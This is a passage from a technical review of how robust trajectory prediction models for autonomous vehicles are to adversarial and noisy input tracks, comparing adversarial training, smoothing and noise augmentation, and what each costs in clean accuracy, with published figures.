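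At the roundabouts, the clean error of Trajectron++ is less than a quarter of ADAPT's, but a 25-centimetre attack raises it to more than seven times ADAPT's. Trajectron++ would still have the lower average error if fewer than about 9% of the tracks were under attack, and real attacks should be much rarer than that. The more practical worry is that ordinary tracking errors might cause the same failure, which this experiment does not test.

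Training data may explain some of the contrast. L-GAP is small, so Schumann and colleagues added nuScenes to it when they trained the models for left turns. They trained the roundabout models only on roundabout data. But this included ADAPT, whose error hardly changed.

Raising the attack limit from 0.25 to 1 metre raises Trajectron++'s error at the roundabouts by only 27%. The model seems to fail as soon as the track departs at all from what it learned. If it were instead reacting too strongly to each position, its error should grow roughly in proportion to the size of the attack.

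The same thing happened to other models in *STEP*, an earlier benchmark by Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025). They trained four predictors on rounD and tested them on altered tracks. The next table gives the minADE6 in metres on tracks altered to mislead Wayformer.

| Model | Clean | 0.25 m | 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 1.36 | 10.18 | 10.23 |
| AutoBot | 1.65 | 14.48 | 14.49 |
| ADAPT | 1.74 | 1.66 | 1.83 |
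| FJMP | 2.02 | 12.64 | 12.66 |

Clean accuracy does not separate the robust model from the fragile ones here. Under attack, the most accurate model and the least accurate one both degrade severely, while ADAPT degrades much less. An attack designed specifically against ADAPT raised its error by 34%, to 2.32 metres, at the 1-metre limit.

Tracks designed to mislead one model misled the others just as badly, apart from ADAPT. *STEP* infers that an attacker would not need to know which predictor a car uses. However, some of the error may come from how the attack rebuilds each track from accelerations and curvatures, which smooths it. *STEP* suggests that this smoothing is why some attacks slightly improved ADAPT's predictions. The other models might fail on any track rebuilt this way, even without an attack. Testing them on tracks rebuilt without any perturbation would show how much of the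 error the attack causes.

### Models with the same clean accuracy

*Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Mohan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests whether equally accurate models are equally robust. It compares three models that predict the path of the car itself at three crossings in Ingolstadt, Germany. The first is a plain feed-forward network and the second is a transformer. The third has the same design as the first, but its training includes another network that is trained to distinguish its paths from those of human drivers. Each model takes as input 97 numbers that describe the car's motion, its lane and the ten nearest road users. On clean data, all three have an average displacement error below 8 centimetres at every crossing. The table gives their final displacement error in metres under a ten-step attack, averaged over the crossings.

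| Model | Crossing 1 | Crossing 2 | Crossing 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 5.30 | 7.99 | 5.88 | 6.39 |
| Transformer | 6.80 | 5.36 | 6.81 | 6.32 |
| Feed-forward, adversarial imitation | 5.85 | 7.97 | 5.27 | 6.36 |

Mohan and colleagues conclude that models with similar clean accuracy can differ substantially in robustness, but their figures are better evidence that robustness depends on the scene than that one of these models is more robust than another. Although the models differ by up to 2.6 metres at a single crossing, each is the best at one crossing, and their averages are within about 1% of each other. The figures also show that a model with an error of a few centimetres on clean data can have an error of several metres under attack.

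The attack is not limited by how cars move, and it can change each of the 97 inputs by 0.05 in its own unit. This moves a position by 5 centimetres, but the same change to lane curvature can make a straight road look like a bend with a radius of 20 metres. Some of the error may therefore be a sensible response to a false road, and an attack with separate limits for each input might rank the models differently.

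### Moving to another dataset

A model can also be fragile if it works only on data like its training data. In *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025) trained predictors on Waymo data and tested them on Argoverse 2, and vice versa. They gave both datasets the same format, with five seconds of history and 4.1 seconds to predict. They compared QCNet and Forecast-MAE with their own much smaller model, EP, which represents tracks, lanes and predictions as polynomials. A polynomial with few coefficients smooths out small irregularities in a track, much as a line fitted to 50 positions is barely affected by the error in any one of them.

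EP comes in two versions. EP-Q learns equally from every road user in a scene, as QCNet does. EP-F gives priority to one selected road user, as Forecast-MAE does. The table shows minFDE6 in metres for models trained on Waymo data.

| Model | Parameters | On Waymo | On Argoverse 2 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 7.6 million | 0.696 | 1.212 | 74% |
| EP-Q | 0.3 million | 0.802 | 1.196 | 49% |
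| EP-F | 0.3 million | 0.825 | 1.333 | 62% |
| Forecast-MAE | 1.9 million | 0.829 | 1.369 | 65% |

QCNet's error increases by the largest percentage, but only EP-Q overtakes it, by less than 2 centimetres. The rest of the order stays the same. The gap is wider on minADE6, where EP-Q's error is 0.61 metres and QCNet's is 0.70. The comparison is a little unfair to QCNet, because the researchers ran out of computer memory and had to limit its input to the nearest 50 road users and 80 map elements.

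The contrast was stronger for models trained on Argoverse 2 and tested on Waymo. EP-Q was the least accurate of these on Argoverse 2, with an ADE of 1.16 metres for a single path against 0.90 for QCNet, but its error did not grow at all on Waymo. When EP-Q was trained on Waymo instead, which supplied more than twice as many examples, its error grew by 78% on Argoverse 2. Yao and colleagues suggest two reasons for this difference. Argoverse 2 has noisier tracks, and moving from noisy tracks to clean ones may be easier than the reverse. The longer history may also have made the Waymo task easier, because some difficult manoeuvres then fall in the observed past instead of the future that the model has to predict. They have not yet run experiments to separate the two explanations.

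The *STEP* results don't show a consistent relationship between accuracy and fragility either. Of four models trained on Argoverse 2, ADAPT had the lowest minADE6 both on that dataset (0.73 metres) and at the German roundabouts (3.06 metres). FJMP was a close second on Argoverse 2, at 0.77 metres, but had the highest error at the roundabouts, at 5.81 metres. AutoBot's error was three times as large as FJMP's on Argoverse 2, but smaller than FJMP's at the roundabouts.

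### What can a comparison between models show?

DeMo++ is both more accurate and more robust to noise than Forecast-MAE, so more accurate predictors are not always more fragile. Accuracy does not guarantee robustness either, since Trajectron++ collapses at the roundabouts while the less accurate ADAPT does not. Robustness tests like these can also help engineers choose between two particular trained models, provided that the perturbations resemble the faults of their own sensors and tracker.

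These comparisons cannot show that accuracy itself causes fragility. The models also differ in design, inputs, training data and number of predicted paths, and their robustness ranking can change with the attack. Even their accuracy ranking on clean data is uncertain. When Schumann and colleagues trained the *STEP* models nine times on different parts of Argoverse 2, AutoBot's scores varied widely, and whether FJMP beat Wayformer at predicting all road users jointly depended on how they divided the data.

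Comparisons between versions of one model are more informative because fewer things differ. On nuScenes, Zhang and colleagues found that giving Trajectron++ a map lowered its error on both clean and attacked tracks. The attacker could not alter the map, and the model could rely less on the track.

QCNet gives a similar result for dataset shift. Yao and colleagues trained one version on only the selected road user in each Waymo scene and another on all the road users. The second version had a lower minADE6 on Waymo, at about 0.34 metres against 0.39. They describe it as less robust because its error rose by 102% from Waymo to Argoverse 2, compared with 88% for the first version. But its error on Argoverse 2 was also lower, at 0.70 metres against 0.74, so the extra training signal improved accuracy on both datasets.

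Wayformer is the clearest case of a conflict between accuracy and robustness. *STEP* tested three versions of it at the roundabouts. The attack is the 25-centimetre one designed against Wayformer, and the figures are minADE6 in metres.

| Training data | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 | 3.21 | 8.25 |
| rounD | 1.36 | 10.18 |
| Argoverse 2, then a little rounD | 1.27 | 9.35 |

Training only on roundabouts more than halved the clean error but raised the error under attack by almost 2 metres. Training first on the larger, more varied dataset and then on roundabouts produced a model that was better than the roundabout-only model on both measures. Some of the roundabout-only model's fragility therefore came from narrow training data rather than from accuracy itself, and was avoidable. The model trained on both datasets was still less robust than the one trained without any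 roundabout recordings, so some trade-off remained.

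## What does training for robustness cost a trajectory predictor?

Retraining a predictor to withstand perturbed tracks usually makes it less accurate on clean ones. Adversarial training repeatedly generates new perturbations against the current model, and the published increases in clean error range from about 3% to just over 50%. Noise-augmented training adds random errors like those of real sensors and trackers, and researchers have measured its effect on clean accuracy less carefully.

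### One step of adversarial training

Adversarial training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the worst error an attacker could cause:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(M_θ(X + δ), Y) ]

M_θ is the predictor, X the past tracks, Y the true future and L a measure of error. The perturbation δ is no larger than ε, and E averages over the training data. The inner part of the formula finds the most harmful perturbation for each scene, and the outer part adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the resulting error.

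Suppose a predictor receives a car's last two positions, half a second apart. It predicts where the car will be in 3 seconds by adding g times the last movement to the latest position. The parameter g starts at 6, which corresponds to constant speed. A car in slow traffic has moved from 0 to 0.5 metres and will speed up slightly, reaching 4 metres. The prediction is 0.5 + 6 × 0.5 = 3.5 metres, so the clean error is 0.5 metres.

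An attacker may move each position by up to 0.5 metres. The training program calculates how the squared error changes with each position. The error grows if the latest position moves back and the earlier one moves forward. When both have moved the full 0.5 metres, they have swapped places, and the car appears to be rolling backwards. The prediction becomes 0 + 6 × (−0.5) = −3 metres, an error of 7 metres.

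The program then keeps the altered track fixed and calculates how the squared error changes with g. The slope is 2 × (−7) × (−0.5) = 7. With a learning rate of 0.1, g falls by 0.7 to 5.3, which lowers the attacked error to 6.65 metres and raises the clean error to 0.85 metres. The next step begins with a new search, because the most harmful perturbation depends on g.

For a car at a steady 10 m/s, the same change would add 3.5 metres of clean error and reduce the effect of the attack by only 0.7 metres. No single value of g suits both cars, but a neural network can learn to react less to small movements than to large ones. A flexible model can therefore give up accuracy mainly where this adds the most robustness, if training finds such a solution.

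### Attacking a model that draws random numbers

Standard adversarial training works poorly on predictors that generate several possible paths, according to Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022) in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*. When they trained one such predictor, AgentFormer, on nuScenes, adversarial training raised the average displacement error of the best of five paths from 1.86 to 2.52 metres on clean data. It lowered the error under a half-metre attack only from 5.09 to 3.81 metres. Their method, RobustTraj, strengthens the attacks used in training and adds three measures to protect clean accuracy.

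AgentFormer is a conditional variational autoencoder, a generative model that combines the observed history with a random code. The code represents what the history doesn't determine, such as which way a car will turn, and each new code produces a different path. This randomness makes harmful perturbations hard to find. A perturbation that increases the error with one set of codes may not increase it with the next, so the search keeps changing direction and ends with a weak perturbation.

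RobustTraj fixes the random code at its most likely value during the search, which gives the search a steady direction. Cao and colleagues call this the deterministic attack. Attacking only one part of the model, either the random code or the encoded history, did less damage. Two search steps per scene were enough for training, which roughly triples the computation. Testing used 20 steps, beyond which longer searches did little more damage.

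### When the history stops being informative

Cao and colleagues attribute much of the accuracy lost on clean tracks to how a generative model learns from noisy histories. The model converts the history X into an internal encoding f(X). Ordinary training doesn't limit how far a small perturbation δ can move this encoding, so f(X + δ) may be much noisier than X + δ itself. A noisy encoding contains little information about the future. In the extreme case, the model learns to ignore it and generates paths from the random code alone, which makes its predictions worse on clean tracks too.

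An experiment with handwritten digits illustrates this. A generative model received the top-left quarter of an image and had to draw the rest. After training on clean quarters, it drew digits that matched the quarter it received, but after training on adversarially perturbed quarters, it drew the same digit for a given random code whatever the quarter contained.

To measure the effect, the researchers gave the completed images to a separate classifier that recognises digits with 99% accuracy. Its confidence in the correct digit, averaged over ten drawings for each of 10,000 test images, fell as the training noise increased. Small adversarial perturbations were enough to break the link between the quarter and the drawing, whereas random black and white pixels had to cover much more of the image to do the same.

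The experiment shows that the failure can happen, but a corner of a digit is less informative than a car's recent motion. A predictor that ignored the history would have no information about the car's speed, and its error would be far above 2.52 metres. Adversarial training can therefore only have weakened the link between history and future in the trajectory predictors, not removed it. Some weakening is appropriate, for the same reason that a Kalman filter should have a lower gain when its measurements are noisier. The question is how much of the weakening exceeds what the perturbations justify.

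### Protecting clean accuracy

RobustTraj's training loss has three terms:

L(X + δ, Y) + L(X, Y) + β‖f(X + δ) − f(X)‖

The first term is the usual adversarial loss. The second is the loss on the clean track, which keeps training the model to treat an undisturbed history as informative. The third, weighted by β, penalises changes in the encoding, much as TRADES penalises changes in the output.

The remaining measure is data augmentation with a vehicle dynamics model. The program changes the acceleration and the rate at which curvature varies in recorded tracks, then calculates the new positions with a bicycle model, which treats a car as having one front and one rear wheel. It pushes each vehicle forward, backward, left or right at random, while a penalty discourages collisions and a limit keeps the vehicle in its lane. The predictor thus trains on a wider range of tracks that a car could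 really drive.

Cao and colleagues added these parts one by one to a smaller AgentFormer without a map. The table gives the ADE in metres, and the clean figures are for the models trained against half-metre attacks.

| Training | Clean | 0.5 m attack | 1 m attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.05 | 6.86 | 11.53 |
| Standard adversarial | 2.75 | 5.44 | 9.20 |
| With the deterministic attack | 2.61 | 3.88 | 4.35 |
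| With the encoding penalty as well | 2.29 | 3.76 | 4.28 |
| With the clean loss as well | 2.23 | 3.71 | 3.83 |
| With augmentation as well | 2.14 | 3.69 | 3.82 |

Nearly all the gain in robustness over standard adversarial training comes from the deterministic attack. The other parts recover 0.47 of the 0.56 metres of lost clean accuracy and also improve robustness slightly. Most of that loss therefore came from the training method and was not necessary for robustness.

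The encoding penalty recovers the most accuracy, which fits Cao and colleagues' explanation, but it works best when β is small. Even with β at 0.01, the clean error falls from 2.61 to 2.19 metres while the attacked error hardly changes. Raising β to 0.1 adds 10 centimetres to the clean error and cuts the attacked error by 15. Beyond that, the clean error keeps rising, to 2.57 metres at β = 10, with no further gain in robustness. A very strong penalty encourages the failure it was meant to prevent, in which the model encodes every history alike.

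### What the 3% figure includes

On the full AgentFormer, RobustTraj lowers the error under a half-metre attack by 46% and raises the clean error by about 3%. The next table adds results for a more realistic attack by Zhang and colleagues, which limits speed and acceleration. All errors in the table are ADE in metres, and both attacks can move each position by up to half a metre.

| Training or defence | Clean | Cao and colleagues' attack | Zhang and colleagues' attack |
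|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.86 | 5.09 | 2.62 |
| Standard adversarial training | 2.52 | 3.81 | 2.86 |
| Augmentation and smoothing in training | 2.17 | 4.14 | 2.72 |
| Detection and smoothing in testing | 2.08 | 4.45 | 2.58 |
| RobustTraj | 1.91 | 2.73 | 2.14 |

Cao and colleagues' attack does not limit acceleration. When positions are half a second apart, shifting them by half a metre in alternating directions implies an acceleration of 8 m/s², about as much as in emergency braking. Shifting them by the 1-metre limit implies 16 m/s². A model could partly resist such attacks by learning to recognise impossible tracks, but RobustTraj also helps against the attack that limits acceleration, so it must do more than recognise such tracks.

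Under the more realistic attack, standard adversarial training is worse than no defence. The attack adds 0.34 metres to the trained predictor's error, compared with 0.76 metres for the undefended model, so training does make it less sensitive. But its clean error is 0.66 metres higher, which outweighs this benefit because error under attack includes clean error.

RobustTraj's small loss of accuracy on clean data may understate what robust training sacrifices. The score counts only the best of five predicted paths, so a predictor that spreads its guesses more widely can keep its score while its most confident path gets worse. The ordinary model also trained only on the recorded tracks. If training on the augmented tracks would have improved it too, the gap would have been larger than 3% had both models used them.

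The result holds for a different kind of generative model too. Social-GAN, an older and much less accurate predictor, went from 4.80 to 4.95 metres on clean tracks and from 10.52 to 5.20 under the half-metre attack. (RobustTraj also prevented all ten collisions in a small test with a planner.)

### Teaching the model to recognise manoeuvres

An image classifier can learn that a perturbed image of a cat still shows a cat, but a future path has no such label. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2022) supply their own labels in *Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction*. Their network compresses each scene into a code with one part for the manoeuvre (going straight, moving left or moving right), one for the time headway (how many seconds a vehicle travels behind the one in front) and one for all other details.

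During training, the network must recover the correct manoeuvre and headway from the attacked track. Labels are available only when a vehicle's intention is clear or another vehicle is visible ahead of it, so the method is semi-supervised. For the other scenes, auxiliary networks check that the codes follow a realistic distribution. Headway, for example, should follow a log-normal distribution, with a median of about 1.07 seconds in the Argoverse 1 data. If an attack makes the network mistake the manoeuvre, training gives the labels extra weight.

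Jiao and colleagues tested this method, which they call SSAT, against attacks that move positions by up to 1 metre. The table gives the ADE in metres on clean tracks and under an attack that maximises average error. For the adversarial methods, each figure under attack is an average over models trained against different attacks.

| Training | Argoverse 1, clean | Attacked | Argoverse 2, clean | Attacked | Apolloscape, clean | Attacked |
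|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.43 | 5.17 | 0.79 | 4.52 | 1.78 | 3.93 |
| Random perturbations | 1.54 | 4.62 | 0.97 | 3.52 | 2.01 | 3.84 |
| Standard adversarial | 1.67 | 3.79 | 1.06 | 3.67 | 1.87 | 3.68 |
| SSAT | 1.75 | 3.51 | 1.20 | 2.67 | 1.87 | 2.90 |
| SSAT with mixing | 1.64 | 3.73 | 1.07 | 3.33 | 1.86 | 3.17 |

SSAT lowers error under attack by 26% to 41%, but raises clean error by 22% on Argoverse 1, 52% on Argoverse 2 and 5% on Apolloscape. These increases are mostly far larger than RobustTraj's. One likely reason is that, after an initial phase on clean data, SSAT updates the model only on successfully attacked tracks. Jiao and colleagues also note that compressing the scene into a short code slightly lowers clean accuracy by itself.

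The version with mixing, which uses Mixup to train on blends of attacked and clean scenes, supports the first explanation. On Argoverse 2, mixing cuts the increase in clean error from 52% to 35%, but loses more than a third of the gain in robustness. RobustTraj's clean loss had no such drawback, perhaps because RobustTraj trains on complete clean and attacked tracks side by side instead of blending them.

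The labels seem to improve the trade-off. On Argoverse 1 and Apolloscape, SSAT with mixing has lower error than standard adversarial training on both clean and attacked inputs. On Argoverse 2, its clean error is a centimetre higher, but its attacked error is 34 centimetres lower.

### Smoothing and detection

Zhang and colleagues avoided adversarial training because it takes a lot of computation and because they expected it to protect poorly against attacks with goals not covered in training. They noticed that attacked tracks often change acceleration, which is rare in normal driving, and based their defences on that difference. One defence adds random perturbations to the training tracks, and another smooths every track with a filter. They tested both on Apolloscape against an attacker who knew which defence was in use, and averaged the change in error over six measures.

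| Defence | Error under attack | Error on normal tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Random perturbations and smoothing in training | −26% | +11% |
| Smoothing in testing only | −13% | +28% |
| Smoothing in testing, only on suspicious tracks | −12% | +6% |

Smoothing tracks only in testing gives the worst trade-off between accuracy and robustness, because the predictor then receives tracks unlike those it trained on. The predictor can adapt to smoothing if it is also used in training. The effect also depends on the model. Random perturbations reduced Trajectron++'s error under attack by 24%, while FQA, which relies mainly on the last two positions, benefited more from smoothing.

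Applying the filter only to suspicious tracks reduces the damage it does to normal ones. The detector flags a track if its acceleration varies too much, which catches 88% of attacks but also 27% of normal tracks. If one track in a thousand were an attack, about 99.7% of flagged tracks would be false alarms. Some would come from vehicles making sharp manoeuvres, when changes in acceleration matter most for prediction.

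### Training on realistic noise

Training for ordinary sensor faults does not require searching for the worst perturbation. Salehi and colleagues retrained DeMo++ and Forecast-MAE on Argoverse 2 tracks with added sensor noise and radio noise. They drew the standard deviation of the radio noise at random between 0.1 and 2 metres, and left the models and their loss functions unchanged. For comparison, they put a Kalman filter in front of the original models.

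Under noise of up to 2 metres, the retrained models' errors stayed within about 1.2 times the noise-free level, compared with 2.5 times for the filtered DeMo++ and 4 times for the filtered Forecast-MAE. With noise of up to 5 metres, well beyond the training range, the retrained models' errors stayed within about 1.5 times the noise-free level, while those of the filtered DeMo++ reached about 3 times and those of the filtered Forecast-MAE about 8 times.

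With 5 metres of noise, the best of six predicted paths had a final error of about 3.0 metres for the filtered DeMo++ and 9.8 metres for the filtered Forecast-MAE. For the retrained versions, the errors were about 1.5 and 1.8 metres. Retraining removed most of the gap between the two models, so Forecast-MAE's greater sensitivity to noise must have come largely from how it was trained.

The comparison puts filtering at an unnecessary disadvantage. Salehi and colleagues used a single filter setting, chosen by trial and error, which assumes position errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. When the real standard deviation is 5 metres, almost 17 times as large, the filter follows the measurements far too closely. A filter that adapted to the noise, or a predictor trained on filtered tracks, might do much better.

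Salehi and colleagues give no score for the retrained models on the original, noise-free tracks, and even their mildest test includes sensor noise. If clean tracks are no harder for a retrained model than noisy ones, the noisy results set an upper limit on its clean error. Retrained DeMo++ has an error of about 1.5 metres under 5-metre noise, and the original has an error of 1.12 metres on clean tracks, so retraining can have raised the clean error by about a third at most. The original's error is already 1.39 metres with sensor noise alone, so the retrained model might be no less accurate in a car with sensors like these.

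Jiao and colleagues found that training a different predictor on random perturbations of up to 1 metre raised its error on unperturbed data by 8% on Argoverse 1, 23% on Argoverse 2 and 13% on Apolloscape.

The type of noise matters as well as its size. A model can learn to average away independent errors but not persistent ones, so Da Silva Martins and colleagues train on noise that drifts. At each time step Δt, the error n changes according to

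n(t+1) = n(t) − θn(t)Δt + σ√Δt ξ(t)

where ξ is a fresh random number with variance 1, θ (unrelated to the model's parameters) sets how quickly old errors fade, and σ sets the size of new ones. If θ is 1 per second and the steps are a tenth of a second apart, each error retains 90% of the previous one. They draw σ separately for each pedestrian from the measured errors of a real tracker, so that some tracks are much worse than others.

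They also use a second model, trained on clean tracks, as a teacher. The teacher predicts from the clean version of each track, and the model in training has to match that prediction from the noisy version. It does not have to match the teacher's confidence, which would be too high for noisy data. Like RobustTraj's clean loss, the teacher preserves a link between undisturbed motion and what is likely to follow.

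Training on specific faults can help a lot if the missing information is available elsewhere in the input. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues also trained predictors on the three faults in their benchmark. The table gives the largest increase in average error that each fault caused.

| Fault | Ordinary training | Training with such faults |
|---|---|---|
| Heading error | 1,445% | 17% |
| Missing map | 111% | 18% |
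| Late detection | 185% | 88% |

A predictor can work out a vehicle's true heading from its past positions, so it can learn not to depend on the reported heading. But after a late detection it may have only one observation, which is not enough to tell whether a car is braking or turning, and training cannot restore that information.

### Does clean accuracy have to fall?

Hagenus and colleagues reviewed 17 papers and concluded that performance in ordinary situations "tends to degrade" when developers train on perturbations. They cite five of the papers, including those by Zhang, Jiao and Muñoz Sánchez and their colleagues. They recommend testing every retrained model on clean data again and mixing clean scenes into the training. RobustTraj's ablations and Jiao and colleagues' mixing experiment support that advice.

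Training for robustness tends to raise clean error, but not always. Roelofs and colleagues, in another of the five papers, studied the effect of deleting irrelevant road users. In one of their experiments, randomly dropping stationary road users during training lowered the clean error by 9%. The effect probably depends on which input the training disturbs. The predictors were using stationary neighbours badly, so learning to rely less on them improved accuracy, whereas learning to rely less on the target's latest positions reduces it.

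A recent experiment on a related task also found no loss. In *SECURE*, Wang, Wang and Lai (2026) studied accident anticipation, in which a model estimates the probability of a crash at each frame of a dashcam video. They continued training an existing model, CRASH, with adversarial perturbations of the features extracted from the video. Four extra penalties kept the outputs and internal features stable under perturbation and close to those of the original model on clean video.

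On clean video from the Dashcam Accident Dataset, the new model had an average precision of 68.7%, compared with 67.2% for CRASH, and an average warning time of 3.13 seconds, compared with 3.02. On a second dataset, its precision was 99.7%, compared with 99.5% for CRASH. When the researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the features, CRASH's precision on the first dataset fell to 63.4%, while the new model's fell only to 68.3%.

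Wang and colleagues suggest that clean accuracy rose because real driving video already contains noise, which the model learned to ignore. That is plausible, but the new model also had extra training. In their ablation, the version without the four penalties has exactly the same scores as the original CRASH, so it does not appear to have had the extra training. Some of the 1.5-point gain may therefore have come from training for longer. The task also differs from trajectory prediction, because a small shift in an estimated probability may not change the ranking of dangerous and safe videos, whereas a small shift in a predicted path always changes its error in metres.

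### Perturbations that were not in the training

Jiao and colleagues tested whether training against one kind of attack protects against others. One of their attacks maximises the average error, another pushes the prediction to the right, and a third pushes it forward. The next table gives SSAT's error in metres. For the rightward and forward attacks, this is only the sideways or forward part of the error, respectively.

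| Attack used in training | Average-error attack | Sideways attack | Forward attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.16 | 1.66 | 3.78 |
| Average-error | 3.24 | 0.73 | 1.45 |
| Sideways | 4.02 | 0.59 | 2.52 |
| Forward | 3.28 | 0.52 | 1.30 |

Adversarial training also protects against every attack left out of training, but not equally. Training against sideways attacks leaves nearly twice as much forward error as training against forward attacks. Training against forward attacks gives the best protection even against sideways ones, perhaps because it makes the model less sensitive to apparent speed, which affects every part of the path. Zhang and colleagues were right that the choice of training attack matters, though adversarial training protects against other attacks better than they expected. This is a fairly easy test, however, because all three attacks use the same kind of search and the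 same 1-metre limit.

Other tests used perturbations that differed more from those in training. Salehi and colleagues' retrained models withstood random noise two and a half times as large as any in their training, which was also random. SECURE was trained on small adversarial perturbations and withstood much larger random noise. It also did better than CRASH when noise was added to the models' own parameters, though both degraded badly at the highest noise level, SECURE to 57.6% and CRASH to 44.7%.

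Training against random errors protects less reliably against deliberate attacks. Jiao and colleagues found that training with random perturbations lowered the error under the average-error attack by only 2% on Apolloscape. On Argoverse 2 it lowered that error by 22%, from 4.52 to 3.52 metres, but raised the forward error under the forward attack from 3.17 to 4.24 metres. A developer who tested only the average-error attack would have concluded that the model had become more robust.

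## What do smoothing and certified guarantees cost?

Unlike robust training, randomized smoothing can leave the predictor unchanged. The software adds different random noise to many copies of the input, runs the predictor on each copy and averages the outputs. A small perturbation usually changes this average less than it changes a single output, and sometimes there is a certified bound, a mathematical limit on how much the average can change. Smoothing requires more computation and usually reduces accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

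### Averaging over noisy copies

For a predictor f, the smoothed predictor is

g(x) = E[f(x + ε)]

where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every input, and E is the average over all possible noise. This average has no simple formula for a neural network, so the software estimates it from N random samples:

g_N(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ f(x + εᵢ)

Suppose f predicts how far sideways a car will be in 3 seconds, given x, the distance in metres it has moved sideways in the last second. A small x means the car is staying in its lane, and a large x means it is moving to the next lane, 3.5 metres away. Let f(x) = 3.5Φ((x − 0.5)/0.1), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Smoothing stretches the curve, giving g(x) = 3.5Φ((x − 0.5)/√(0.01 + σ²)).

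The table shows what happens if the tracker reports 0.4 metres for a car that has moved 0.7 metres, assuming that f is exactly right at 0.7. All distances are in metres.

| σ | Steepest slope | Prediction at 0.7 | Error | Prediction at 0.4 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.0 | 3.42 | 0 | 0.56 | 2.87 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 3.22 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 2.58 |
| 0.25 | 5.2 | 2.70 | 0.72 | 1.24 | 2.18 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.28 | 1.14 | 1.48 | 1.94 |

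Adding noise of 0.1 metres increases clean error by 20 centimetres and reduces error under the perturbation by 28 centimetres. Increasing the noise from 0.25 to 0.5 metres adds another 42 centimetres of clean error and reduces error under the perturbation by only 23. With the most noise, the model predicts that the car will end up close to the lane line, which is unlikely whether or not the car is changing lanes.

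Smoothing has no effect on a linear forecast, because the positive and negative errors it introduces cancel on average. Two-point extrapolation is linear, so after smoothing it still multiplies tracking noise by 43. Estimating the average from 20 samples with σ = 0.25 metres also adds a random error of 43 × 0.25/√20, or about 2.4 metres. Smoothing can therefore help a predictor whose output changes abruptly with its input, but not one that responds strongly and steadily to every position.

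### Smoothed predictors under attack

Schumann and colleagues tested smoothing in their 2026 comparison of Trajectron++ and ADAPT, on L-GAP left turns and rounD roundabouts. They used the drivable attack from *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025) and averaged over 20 noisy copies.

The researchers tried two kinds of noise. Position noise shifts each past position independently. When positions are a tenth of a second apart, noise of 25 centimetres implies accelerations of around 61 m/s², so no car could drive the noisy tracks. Control noise changes the car's accelerations and curvatures, as the attack does. The researchers scaled it so that the accumulated position error roughly matches σ. For ten past positions, a σ of 25 centimetres corresponds to acceleration noise of about 1.4 m/s².

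They smoothed every model at test time. For the roundabouts, they also trained versions of each model on noisy tracks, using one new noisy copy of each track per pass through the data, which adds little computation. The table gives the ADE in metres with σ = 0.25 metres, first on clean tracks and then under an attack limited to 25 centimetres.

| Noise | Trajectron++, left turns | ADAPT, left turns | Trajectron++, roundabouts | ADAPT, roundabouts |
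|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.473 / 0.663 | 1.169 / 1.867 | 0.116 / 4.989 | 0.537 / 0.655 |
| Position, testing only | 0.471 / 0.637 | 1.420 / 1.617 | 0.341 / 1.405 | 1.504 / 1.582 |
| Control, testing only | 0.637 / 0.749 | 1.164 / 1.509 | 0.533 / 2.822 | 0.494 / 0.541 |
| Position, training and testing | – | – | 0.300 / 1.171 | 1.174 / 1.185 |
| Control, training and testing | – | – | 0.376 / 0.487 | 0.647 / 0.669 |

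Smoothing preserves accuracy in non-adversarial settings for three of the four combinations, if the engineer chooses the right kind of noise. The exception is Trajectron++ at the roundabouts, where the clean error rises from 0.116 metres to at least 0.300 under every setting tested. That increase may be small in absolute terms, but it makes the error more than two and a half times as large. Schumann and colleagues mention this exception in their discussion of the results, but their abstract says that smoothing improves robustness "without compromising accuracy in non-adversarial settings", and their conclusion describes the loss of accuracy as marginal at most.

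Trajectron++ also gains the most from smoothing at the roundabouts, where its error without smoothing jumps to 5 metres under even the smallest attack. On the left turns, where its error grows more gradually between the two smaller attacks, smoothing doesn't raise its clean error but cuts the attacked error by only 4%. This fits the idea that smoothing helps mainly when a model's output changes abruptly. ADAPT has the best results overall. Control noise in testing barely changes its clean error on the left turns and halves its error under a 1-metre attack, from 2.95 to 1.43 metres. At the roundabouts, the same noise lowers its error on both clean and attacked tracks. Schumann and colleagues suggest that smoothing can reduce overfitting.

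The wrong kind of noise can make predictions much worse. Adding position noise in testing nearly triples ADAPT's clean error at the roundabouts, perhaps because the noisy tracks look nothing like real driving. Adding control noise of 1 metre in testing doubles the error of Trajectron++ under attack there, to 10.6 metres. An engineer would have to test each model to find a suitable setting, and the best setting for clean tracks may not be the best under attack.

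Training on noisy tracks helps Trajectron++ a good deal, especially with control noise, which then keeps its error under attack to 0.487 metres. The model is then more accurate than unsmoothed ADAPT on clean tracks and under attacks of up to half a metre. But none of the versions trained on noise was tested without averaging, so some or even most of this improvement may come from the training alone.

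The measured errors under attack may also be too low. When Trajectron++ is trained and tested with 1 metre of control noise, its error is 0.916 metres on clean tracks and 0.892 metres under the 25-centimetre attack. An attacker could always leave the track unchanged, so the worst-case error cannot be lower than the clean error. The search must have missed tracks that cause larger errors, perhaps because the added randomness makes them harder to find, as it did with AgentFormer.

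### How common would attacks have to be?

Whether smoothing lowers the average error for Trajectron++ at the roundabouts depends on how many tracks are under attack. Let p be that share. With position noise in training and testing, the average error is 0.300(1 − p) + 1.171p. Without smoothing, it is 0.116(1 − p) + 4.989p. The two are equal when

p = 0.184/(0.184 + 3.818) ≈ 4.6%

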